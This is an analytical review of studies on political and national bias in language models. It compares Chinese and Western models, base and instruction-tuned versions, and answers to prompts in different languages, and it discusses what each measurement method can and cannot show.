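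Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) help settle this in *IssueBench* because they used the same method throughout. They collected 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots, including same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the Chinese Communist Revolution, and put each into 1,000 real writing requests such as "write a blog about …". Another model then judged whether each text was for the issue, against it or neutral. They tested eight models from late 2024, three of them versions of Qwen 2.5 and the other five American models from the Llama, OLMo and GPT families.

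Röttger and colleagues compared each pair of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models take each stance equally often and 1 if their stances never overlap. Averaged over all the issues, the largest divergence between any two models was 0.02. Röttger and colleagues call this an extremely high degree of similarity, though the models were not identical. Two models would have a divergence of about 0.02 on an issue if one supported it in half its texts and opposed it in the rest, while the other supported it in a third and opposed it in two thirds.

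The models diverged most by far on China's political system and its internet restrictions. The largest Qwen model mostly wrote positively about the political system and was often neutral about the restrictions, while the American models leaned negative on both. On same-sex marriage, Qwen was as supportive as the other models. The method was the same throughout, so the subject must account for most of this contrast. But all the Chinese models were Alibaba's, so the exception could be due to the company rather than the country.

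The models' "American" values are probably liberal ones. In the same study, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters, and they opposed the death penalty much more than Democrats did. Haslett and colleagues' American sample includes voters from both parties, so Chinese and American models may share a liberal outlook that many Americans reject.

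Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, applied a similar method to 60 issues from news about China and the United States. They compared GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. The average divergence between the American pair and the Chinese pair was 0.056, nearly three times the largest average in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the newer study used fewer prompts per issue and pooled the models by country. The Chinese models were more favourable or neutral on subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, and more critical of American influence abroad.

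Even on the China-related issues, some models from the same country differed more than models from different countries. When asked in English, DeepSeek wrote critically 34% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 33%. The gap was seven points between the American models GPT-4o-mini and Llama (40%), and also between the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen (27%). Lim and Röttger describe their findings on country of origin as descriptive, not causal.

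One objection is that moral surveys make models look alike because the questions are too easy. *AdAEM*, a paper that introduces a way to generate new value questions automatically, argues that generic or outdated questions capture only the safety values that all models share. This is a fair objection to a ranking in which every model puts preventing harm near the top. It is a weaker objection to Haslett and colleagues' result, because their questions about homosexuality and corporal punishment clearly divide people.

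Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model recommends in a dilemma. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six Chinese and four American models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Schwartz questionnaire and then 1,440 questions in which two values conflict, such as security and personal freedom. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 6 for each value, and the researchers measured how far each value rose or fell relative to the others between the questionnaire and the conflict questions. Tradition became more important in all ten models, by 0.78 on average, and conformity became less important in nine, by 0.99. A model that rates tradition low on a survey may therefore give it considerable weight in a specific case.

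That makes it risky to infer from the surveys alone that Chinese and American models would give the same advice. But most of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found went in the same direction in nearly all the models, whatever their country. Benevolence, for instance, also rose in all ten.

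## Whether a base model that shows no preference has none

A model's survey answers can be a poor guide to its choices in a dilemma, and they are even less reliable for a base model, which nobody has trained to answer questions. Yet the argument that post-training causes national differences depends on base models that looked roughly neutral about China when researchers questioned them. Alibaba's post-training created a preference if Qwen's base model had none, but it may only have made an existing preference visible if the test could not detect it. In that case, changing the post-training data might hide the preference without removing it, and another company that built on the same base model could make it visible again.

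### What an answer-token probability of 0.99 means

Bladon and Bent's forced-choice test can measure a preference only if the model puts substantial probability on the letters A and B. Six of their seven base models put at least 0.99 there, but Mistral's put only 0.0004. Its score of −0.73 is therefore a ratio of two tiny numbers and leaves out 99.96% of the probability. Bladon and Bent kept Mistral in the analysis but flagged every conclusion about it for this reason.

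The other six evidently recognise the format. The web has many multiple-choice tests, so a base model can learn that a letter comes next. But a preference affects the score only if the model also judges the two countries and links its judgement to the right letter. A base model that always preferred the letter A, whatever the story, could have an answer-token probability of 0.99, and its score would still average to zero once the countries were swapped. A model that assessed the story and found both sides equally justified would get the same score.

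Some models fail like this. Bladon and Bent dropped two very small ones, TinyLlama and Pythia-410M, because they always chose the same letter. DeepSeek's base model hardly distinguished the "more justifiably" question from the "less justifiably" one. Its scores on the two questions correlated at +0.91 across the stories, compared with −0.62 for the instruction-tuned Qwen.

Base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters usually do fairly well on multiple-choice exams, so they can link a fact to a letter. Linking a judgement to a letter is harder, because a base model predicts what a document's author would write next, and nothing in these stories indicates who the author is. If half the authors the model has learned from would favour China at odds of 9 to 1, and the other half would favour its opponent at the same odds, the model's best prediction is 50% for each letter. It would then score zero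 for preference even though it has learned two strong preferences, and post-training could make one of them the default without teaching the model anything new about China.

The instruction-tuned models provide more direct evidence that a single-letter answer can fail to reveal a preference. GLM scored −0.10 in the forced choice, with an answer-token probability of 0.99, but −2.47 after writing a sentence or two of reasoning. When Bladon and Bent replaced that reasoning with a fixed neutral passage, GLM scored −0.32, so most of the change came from the content of its reasoning rather than from the extra text alone. They suggest that Zhipu's post-training changed the model's first token but left the preference in its reasoning intact. Gemma's result was less clear, because the neutral passage alone moved its score from −1.01 to −2.35, and its own reasoning moved it further, to −4.65. If an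 instruction-tuned model can look neutral when it answers with one letter but lean strongly against China after a sentence of reasoning, a base model might too.

Bladon and Bent argue that their test works on Qwen, since it finds a strong preference in the instruction-tuned version. This shows that the stories can reveal a preference in a model trained to answer questions, but the base model has had no such training. They accept that base models may have preferences the test doesn't elicit. Still, the base model's neutral score is good evidence against the simplest corpus explanation, that Chinese training text leads directly to answers that favour China.

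All seven base models scored slightly below zero on China. If the scores were independent and equally likely to fall above or below zero, all seven would fall on the same side only 2 times in 128 (p = 0.016). They are not independent, because the models answered the same stories and probably learned from much of the same web text. Still, the slight lean they share could be a weak sign of a stronger view in the training text.

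### Base models that may not be base models

The comparison also assumes that the released base model has had no assistant training, and GLM 4's base model is the clearest reason to doubt this. Its preferences across the eight countries had a spread of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 to 8.9 for the other six base models and 7.7 to 33.6 for their instruction-tuned versions. On this measure, GLM's base model looks like one that has already been post-trained. Zhipu's later training reduced the spread to 3.8 points, while every other company's training increased the spread of its own model.

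Bladon and Bent therefore had good reason to leave GLM out of their claim that base models are neutral, but the exclusion risks circular reasoning. The main evidence that GLM's base is contaminated is that it has clear preferences, and if researchers exclude base models with clear preferences, the remaining ones will look neutral. The later drop in spread adds some support for contamination, but Zhipu's post-training could also have flattened a preference that came from ordinary text. In that case GLM would be a real counterexample. It would also fit poorly with a simple national explanation, because this Chinese base model leaned against China more than the finished Llama and Gemma did.

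Newer releases are no easier to interpret. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, a user who planned to do all the post-training independently asked Alibaba's Qwen team whether Qwen3.5-9B-Base had already had instruction tuning, preference training or safety training. Nobody had answered on the page by late July 2026. The model card describes the release as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second phrase may just describe the whole Qwen3.5 family.

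Qwen intends this base model for fine-tuning and research, not for direct conversation. But according to the model card, the developers trained the control tokens that mark the beginning and end of a chat turn, so that others could fine-tune the model efficiently in the official chat format. Qwen reports the same about a larger base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. Training these tokens presumably required some text in that format, but it is unclear how much the developers used or whether it contained an assistant's replies.

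Alibaba isn't the only developer to include instruction data in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues' table of open corpora lists FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, Marin 8B and SmolLM3. If a base model answers a plain question like an assistant, that is only weak evidence that its developer added such data, because the model could have learned to do so from the many chatbot conversations now on ordinary web pages.

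If a developer has already put some of its post-training values into the base model, the difference between the base and post-trained models understates what those values contributed. For Qwen 2.5, this would probably strengthen Bladon and Bent's conclusion. Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned models to write part of its pretraining data. If those models favoured China, their text should have moved the base model towards China, but the base model was neutral on the forced choice. For GLM, it would mean that nobody outside Zhipu knows what the model preferred before those values were added, so the measured shift of +1.36 is weak evidence of the overall effect of its post-training.

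### Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models

Researchers have also compared base and instruction-tuned models on other values, and the results vary by model. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between a local norm and a personal preference. In one case, a young visitor from Niger finishing a meal in an American restaurant can either tip 15–20%, as people there expect, or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The 318,720 cases vary in the countries, ages, genders and preferences of the people involved.

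Post-training moved Llama 3.1 8B furthest towards personal preference and Qwen3 4B slightly the same way. It moved DeepSeek 7B towards the local norm, and Mistral 7B even further in that direction. The two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, therefore moved in opposite directions, and Qwen moved the same way as the American model, Llama. Post-training did not give these models national values in any simple way. This does not contradict the shifts in country favourability, because the models were choosing between local norms and personal preferences in many countries, not judging China's conduct.

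Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' model cards. Meta says it trained Llama with human feedback for helpfulness and safety, which might encourage a model to respect what a person wants. Mistral AI presents its instruction-tuned model mostly as a demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune. Their explanation is plausible, but Borah and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and the model cards are too vague to test it.

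The base models are also a weak point in this study. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the two options, so a base model that chose without understanding the task would follow the norm about half the time. Any instruction-tuned model with a consistent tendency would then appear to have moved away from its base, and two models with opposite tendencies would appear to have moved in opposite directions. The concern is greatest for Mistral, whose base model put almost no probability on A or B in Bladon and Bent's test, although that test used different prompts.

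The earlier paper *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) shows how hard it can be to question a base model at all. It collected 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike that a friend has cooked for you. Each of the two actions stands for certain values, in this case the friend's care or your own honesty. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers tried to compare three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The original instructions did not work on the base models, so the researchers made at least 20 attempts per model to find a prompt that did. The best prompt had four worked examples in a chat format. Even then, Llama 2 70B chose "Action 1" for all 30 dilemmas they tried, and Mixtral 8x7B repeated the question.

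Only the Llama 3 70B base model gave usable answers. Its net preference for traditional values was 3.64%, so it chose actions with those values slightly more often than it rejected them. After post-training, this fell to 0.08%. Its preferences on the other cultural values hardly changed, although the instruction-tuned model put more weight on positive emotions such as joy and optimism. Chiu and colleagues conclude that post-training did not seem to influence the model's cultural preferences, perhaps because Western sources dominate both its pretraining and its post-training data.

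This fits the view that base models already have cultural values, but the evidence comes from one American model, and the method could have made its two versions look more alike than they are. The worked examples included answers as well as dilemmas. In one, a park ranger approaches campers who may be damaging a protected area. In another, a scientist abandons a promising drug because some patients suffer severe side effects. The base model could have picked up a cautious, responsible attitude from these examples along with the format. Chiu and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 could do the task when Llama 2 could not because Meta trained it on far more text (15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion), or on text that resembled the task. If the reason was the resemblance, the only base model they could measure may also have been the least typical.

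### What open training data add

When developers publish their training data, researchers can check whether a base model's weak answers match that data. Ceron and colleagues sampled six datasets and had two language models label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Four of the datasets come from successive stages of OLMo 3's training, and the other two, RefinedWeb and the Pile, are the pretraining data of two other models.

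| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
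| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The post-training data contain less political content than the pretraining data, but that content is much more one-sided. The true left-to-right ratios may be even higher, because on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then measured the stance of each dataset on eight policy issues as (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. If 80 documents support more welfare spending and 20 oppose it, the stance is +0.6. The fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance than the combined pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did on three.

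The base models' own stances were weak. OLMo 3's base had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and neither did Falcon 2. Pythia had none on four, and often failed to give a valid answer. Yet the correlation between a model's stances and those in its pretraining data was 0.92 for OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. (For Pythia it was 0.66, with a confidence interval that includes zero.)

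A base model's stances can be weak and still correlate highly with those in a corpus, because correlation ignores their overall size. Suppose a corpus has stances of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.4 on three issues, and the base model has stances of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.04. Each of the model's answers looks almost neutral, but the correlation is exactly 1. A high correlation is probably the best evidence here that a base model can have a real pattern of opinion even when each answer looks weak on its own.

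The study is not conclusive, since it covers only eight issues and all the datasets lean the same way. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a base model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. The study also covers only English text and opinions about policies rather than countries, so it is unclear whether preferences between countries develop the same way.

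The same idea could be applied to country favourability. If Qwen's base model ranked the eight countries in roughly the same order as the instruction-tuned version, but with much smaller differences, post-training would seem to have amplified an existing pattern. If the two orders were unrelated, post-training would be more likely to have created the preference. Bladon and Bent suggest also testing the published checkpoints of models like OLMo. That could show when a preference appears, but OLMo's developer is American, so it would not show what Alibaba did when training Qwen.

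### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

A neutral score on the forced choice has at least three possible explanations. The base model may have no preference, it may have one that it cannot express by choosing a letter, or it may have learned opposing views that cancel out. Other tests should distinguish these cases.

| Test | No preference | A preference it cannot express as a letter | Opposing views that cancel out |
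| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Forced choice with worked examples | Near zero | Clear preference | Near zero |
| Scored continuations | Near zero | Clear preference | Depends on the kind of document |
| Identical light post-training of several base models | Little difference between them | Clear difference between them | Depends on which view the training brings out |

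Adding worked examples to the prompt is the smallest change. They teach the format, so they would help a base model that has a preference but does not know how to answer. To avoid teaching values too, researchers could use factual examples, such as which of two countries has the larger population, with A and B correct equally often. Asking the model similar questions would also show whether it can match what it knows to a letter. A neutral score on the values questions would be much more informative if the model got the factual ones right.

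Scored continuations avoid the letters entirely. The researcher writes possible endings to a story and compares how probable the model finds them. The log-probability of an ending is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. After a dispute between China and Canada, one could compare "China had acted reasonably" with "Canada had acted reasonably". But the model might just find the word "China" more likely, so the researcher should subtract the same comparison for "unreasonably":

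score = [log P(China, reasonably) − log P(Canada, reasonably)] − [log P(China, unreasonably) − log P(Canada, unreasonably)].

With invented values of −9.0, −10.0, −9.5 and −10.2, the score is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. Without the correction it would be 1.0, mostly because the model assigned a high probability to text about China.

This test suits base models because they are trained to continue text. It can also reveal opposing views within one model. A model that had learned both perspectives might favour China when the story began like a Xinhua report and Canada when it began like a Reuters report. But a probable sentence is not necessarily the model's own judgement, and a model could predict Xinhua's wording very well without favouring China when a user asks for its opinion.

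Giving the base models identical light post-training comes closest to answering the question that matters for users. Researchers would fine-tune the Qwen, Llama and Baichuan base models on the same small set of examples, none of which mention countries or politics, and then give all three the conflict stories. If only Qwen favoured China, the difference would have to come from the base models, since everything else was the same. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models on the same data, and Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two base models, but neither group measured preferences between countries.

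A chatbot that wrote the examples could pass on its own preferences even if none of them mentioned a country, as Liu, Xu and colleagues found with other values. The same examples can also affect two base models differently. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with several sets of examples, ideally including some written by people. If Qwen favoured China after every set, the examples would be an unlikely explanation.

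## What changing the language of the prompt can show

The companies behind the most popular chatbots mostly keep their base models private, so outsiders cannot compare those chatbots before and after post-training. But anyone can ask a chatbot the same question in two languages. Three of the main studies did this with Chinese and English and drew different conclusions. Waight and colleagues took differences between the answers as a sign that state media influence commercial models. Pan and Xu concluded that training text cannot fully explain why Chinese models refuse so often. Bladon and Bent could not show that post-training makes the effect of language larger.

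All three studies assume that a model's answer depends more on training text in the language of the question than on text in other languages. For example, a model learns which words follow Xi Jinping's name in Chinese mostly from Chinese documents. Text in other languages still has some influence, because a multilingual model also learns connections between languages.

### More favourable answers in Chinese

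If Chinese state media influence commercial models, a question about China's government should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues preregistered this prediction and tested it on GPT-3.5. They asked 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries, such as whether a parliament is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that raters could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese-language question.

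Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For the other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-3.5 was therefore not more positive about politics in general when it wrote in Chinese.

The researchers repeated the test on four models with a larger set of questions and a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For several models, Chinese-language questions also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

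Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so Waight and colleagues also used 822 questions from WildChat users and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of a small hand-labelled sample of these conversations, the user wanted the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document. Any slant could therefore reach people who never used the chatbot.

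These results show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show that state media are the reason. People may write more favourably about their own country than foreigners do, even without government involvement.

### The same comparison in 37 other countries

If national pride were the whole explanation, models should favour a country in its own language whether or not its press is free. Waight and colleagues tested this on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Vietnam and Sweden qualify, but no Spanish-speaking country does, because no single government controls most of what people write in Spanish. The team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's institutions and leaders, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

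The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local language. English is a useful baseline because a badly run government should get a poor review in either language.

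The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. When they asked about the United States in each local language, the answers did not generally follow the pattern, so the languages of less free countries do not simply make a model more positive about every government. However, the models did tend to be somewhat more favourable to China in those languages.

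The models in the published study are now out of date, so the team repeated the test on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's article in Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Messing, a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable local-language answers for current models.

The correlation is very strong, but countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. They may have less text online, and companies may put less effort into post-training in their languages. A free press could also produce part of the pattern. If Danish newspapers criticise Danish politicians in more detail than the English-language press does, a model will be more critical in Danish. The media would still be influencing the model, but not through state-scripted news.

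The judge also chose the answer more favourable to the *country*, which is not always the one more favourable to its government. Where possible, the questions about leaders covered two people in power and two from the opposition, and praise for an opposition leader is little evidence of government influence.

### Refusals change less with language

Pan and Xu used the comparison to test whether gaps in Chinese-language text explain the high refusal rates of Chinese models. If the gaps do explain them, these models should refuse far less often in English, which has plenty of text about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests.

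The researchers tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese and the other models in both Chinese and English. They report that every model tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, although the difference must be tiny for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which hardly ever refused. Each model's difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model refuses 40% of questions in Chinese and 32% in English, while an American model refuses 2% and 1%. Switching to English lowers the Chinese model's refusal rate by 8 percentage points but still leaves it 31 points above the American model's.

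Pan and Xu conclude that training text may contribute but cannot explain the full gap. This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese models refuse only because of gaps in Chinese-language text, but a weaker one against other explanations based on training data. For example, if a company removed critical pages in both languages, its model would know little about these subjects in either.

### Chinese prompts and base models

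Bladon and Bent had matched pairs, which the other two studies lacked, so they could test whether changing the prompt's language affected the two versions of a model differently. They gave both versions of each model the conflict stories in Chinese and in English. In the table, a positive number means that the model favoured China more in Chinese than in English.

| Family | Change after post-training | Change in the base model | Difference |
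| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral (France) | +2.64 | +0.60 | +2.04 |
| Llama (US) | +0.69 | +0.06 | +0.63 |
| Gemma (US) | +0.61 | +0.13 | +0.48 |
| Yi (China) | +0.88 | +0.22 | +0.66 |
| GLM (China) | +0.25 | +0.81 | −0.56 |
| Baichuan (China) | −0.47 | +0.32 | −0.79 |
| Qwen (China) | −0.99 | +0.13 | −1.12 |

Five of the seven instruction-tuned models moved towards China, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.45). Their average change was about 0.52, compared with 0.32 for the base models, and a paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.66). The paper's subtitle says the language of the prompt amplifies the bias, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge they cannot show this for the models as a group.

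The seven differences don't rule out an effect of post-training either. They vary so much that the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about −0.8 to +1.2, so post-training could add a substantial language effect, or remove one, without this test detecting it.

All seven base models moved towards China, and seven moves in the same direction would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016). The average change is small, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.4, but it is what one would expect if Chinese training text is more favourable to China than English text is.

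However, the translations could have caused this change. Claude translated the stories into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and all seven base models received the same translations. That style may itself have led the models to favour China. Bladon and Bent warn that using a language model as translator could affect all their comparisons between languages.

Qwen favoured China most in English (+2.91), less in Chinese (+1.92) and least in French (+0.89), which does not fit the idea that a Chinese prompt brings out a Chinese point of view. Bladon and Bent suggest that Qwen's preference was already so strong in English that Chinese could not increase it. But log-odds have no upper limit, and Qwen reached +4.95 on sovereignty disputes. A ceiling also wouldn't explain why the preference was weaker in Chinese than in English.

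The prompt language also changes the size of the national gap. Adding the changes in the table to the English scores reduces the gap between the Chinese and Western instruction-tuned models from about 2.1 log-odds to about 0.75. Mistral accounts for much of the reduction, but the gap still roughly halves without it. One possible reason is that Western companies do most of their post-training in English. Post-training lowered Llama's score for China by about 0.75 in English but only about 0.1 in Chinese.

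#### Mistral in French

Mistral, the only French model, scored −1.46 on favourability towards France when prompted in English but +0.45 when prompted in French. Bladon and Bent present this as an example of the prompt's language bringing out a preference for the developer's country.

The English score is unreliable because Mistral's answer-token probability was only 0.09 in English, compared with 0.60 in French, so some of the apparent change may come from the measurement. Mistral's answers were also more favourable to China in French, by 1.13, which a preference for France would not explain.

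In Bladon and Bent's table, six of the seven models have positive scores for France when prompted in French, and Gemma's (+0.57) is higher than Mistral's. This contradicts their statement that no instruction-tuned model other than Mistral had a positive score for France in any language. Mistral changed the most, but models from non-French developers can evidently also favour France slightly when the prompt is in French.

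### What the comparison measures

Suppose that a model's score in language *L* has two parts:

*Y*(*L*) = *G* + *S*(*L*),

where *G* is the same in every language and *S*(*L*) is specific to one. The difference between Chinese and English is then

*Y*(Chinese) − *Y*(English) = *S*(Chinese) − *S*(English).

*G* cancels out, so the comparison cannot detect a slant that is equally strong in both languages. A model that scores +3 on favourability towards China in both Chinese and English shows the same zero difference as a neutral model.

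This is a practical problem with DeepSeek's models. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 directly with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions in both languages. Messing later ranked nine current models in each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

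The difference between languages can also understate the effect of the corpus. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted Chinese news changed Llama 2's English answers as well as its Chinese ones, and comparing the two languages cancels out the change they share. But the comparison can overstate the effect, because *S*(*L*) includes more than the corpus. A company might train its model carefully on political questions in English but hardly at all in Chinese, or run a serving filter that recognises only Chinese keywords. Either would produce a difference between languages even if the training text were the same in both.

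Waight and colleagues point out that companies could remove the difference between answers in different languages, for instance by translating questions before the model answers them. That would hide the influence of state media on the model without removing it.

Subtracting the base model's language difference from the instruction-tuned model's leaves the part that appeared during post-training, which Bladon and Bent tested. The three studies therefore addressed different questions.

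| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waight and colleagues | Favourability of written answers about China's politics | Chinese and English answers from the same American model | More favourable in Chinese |
| Pan and Xu | Refusal rate | The language difference within a model and the gap between Chinese and American models | Language difference much smaller |
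| Bladon and Bent | Country favourability in conflicts | The language difference before and after post-training | No clear change |

All three results can be true at once. If Chinese text makes a base model somewhat more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, the finished model can keep that difference without post-training adding to it. A company can also teach its model to refuse political questions in every language, which would create a large gap between Chinese and American models but only a small one between the same model's answers in different languages.

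### A test on Taiwan

Taiwan is also a useful test because Bladon and Bent's stories could not cover it. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions in English and traditional Chinese, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, did not evade the question and avoided phrases such as "province of China". The score therefore measures agreement with one side of a political dispute. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and did most of the scoring himself. He also used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in the test, as a research assistant.

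The eleven American and French models passed an average of 7.7 questions in Chinese and 8.3 in English. The six Chinese models averaged 2.5 in Chinese and 1.7 in English. As with refusals, the developer's country made a much larger difference than the language. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, so comparing their scores across languages would not reveal their slant. For some questions to Qwen3 Max, the service returned an error instead of an answer, which suggests that the service filters some questions or answers.

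Six of the eleven Western models did worse in Chinese, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 (both scored 8 in Chinese and 10 in English). Two did better in Chinese, and three had equal scores. The lower Chinese scores fit the idea that Chinese training text contains more of Beijing's point of view, but most of the differences are only one or two questions. Ko reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models, although his results table shows unequal scores for only 12.

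Three Chinese models did worse in English. Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2.5 each lost one point, while DeepSeek Chat dropped from 5 to 1. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have deliberately trained its model to promote China's position to foreigners, though he calls this speculative. He reports DeepSeek's drop as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the test he used is unreliable for so few questions. Only four answers changed, all from pass to fail. Four coin tosses would all match with probability 2/16, so the exact p-value is 0.125.

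The choice of script is a simpler explanation than propaganda. Taiwan uses traditional characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, so a question in traditional characters may lead a model to draw more on Taiwanese text, which usually treats Taiwan as a country. DeepSeek's higher score in Chinese would then come from its training text. Ko did not test simplified Chinese but expects it to produce answers closer to Beijing's position. If DeepSeek scored much lower on the same ten questions in simplified characters, that would favour the script explanation.

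## Models that share data or a base across countries

Changing the prompt language doesn't change the model, so this method cannot separate the effects of a company's corpus from those of its post-training. Researchers could separate them better by giving the same base model to a Chinese company and an American company and having each post-train it for its own customers. Any difference between the finished models would then come from post-training. They would need several such pairs, because companies in the same country can also produce very different models.

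The closest existing pair may be Tulu 3 8B, from the American Allen Institute for AI, and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Rager, Wendler and colleagues note in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that both start from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu's developers wanted a balanced assistant and used a broad mix of data, including human preferences, while DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. Rager and colleagues did not compare the pair on political subjects, and because the training differs in so many ways, any difference would be hard to attribute to the country.

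Chinese and Western companies may have trained on similar corpora. Some companies have also retrained models from other countries. Japanese companies have retrained Chinese models, the Chinese company DeepSeek has retrained American ones, and the American company Perplexity has retrained DeepSeek's.

### How similar the corpora are

If Chinese and Western companies used nearly the same pretraining text, an ordinary comparison of their models would be close to the ideal test. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) collects the little that Chinese developers disclose about their data. 01.AI says that 80% of Yi's data came from Common Crawl, which many Western developers also use. For InternLM, another Chinese model, Chinese and English web pages made up 86% of the text. Baichuan does not say which languages its data contains, and DeepSeek does not disclose its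 sources.

Alibaba says only that English and Chinese made up a significant portion of the data for Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen 2.5. This neither confirms nor refutes Bladon and Bent's assumption that Qwen's corpus was mainly Chinese.

Because the disclosures contain so little detail, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in the models' abilities. They tested six Chinese models (Qwen 2.5, Yi 1.5, InternLM, Baichuan 2 and two small DeepSeek models) and four Western ones (Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2), all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 21 language variants included Mandarin, Cantonese, minority languages of China such as Tibetan and Uyghur, other Asian languages, and five European ones.

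One test measured how well a model predicts the same sentence in different languages. For a text in language *L* and its English version, the score is

information parity = NLL(English) / NLL(*L*),

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the text surprises the model more. If a model has an NLL of 40 on an English sentence and 50 on the Mandarin translation, its score for Mandarin is 0.8. If the Tibetan translation has an NLL of 160, the score for Tibetan is 0.25. (These numbers are invented.) The real scores were averages over 997 sentences. A second test used 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages.

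Wang and colleagues then compared the average Chinese model with the average Western model across the languages. For base models, the correlation was 0.93 on information parity and 0.98 on reading comprehension, and the figures for the instruction-tuned versions were nearly the same. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin but had no general advantage in China's minority languages. In a separate test, every model was bad at recognising Kazakh in the script used in China, and Meta's Llama 3 did best on Uyghur.

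Wang and colleagues say the similarity is consistent with shared training resources and pressure to do well on the same international benchmarks. That is plausible, but a high correlation is weak evidence that the corpora are alike. The web has far more French than Tibetan, so almost any two models trained on it will be better at French than at Tibetan. If two corpora differed only in their share of Chinese text, the models would probably differ mainly in Chinese and perform similarly in other languages, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues found.

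A model that can read Tibetan must have learned from some Tibetan text, and a model that cannot recognise Kazakh was probably trained on very little Kazakh. But a model's ability in a language reveals almost nothing about which documents it learned from. A model that learned Mandarin from *People's Daily* could read a passage about volcanoes as well as one that learned it from Taiwanese newspapers, yet describe the Communist Party very differently.

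Even the amount of training text is hard to infer. Instruction tuning raised Llama 3's reading scores by a median of 25%, so part of what looks like language ability is skill at answering questions. The Chinese base models did better than the Western ones in nearly every language except those where all the models were weak. They may have been trained on more multilingual text or on more instruction-style data. Information parity has a similar problem, because a model that is worse at English gets a higher score for every other language.

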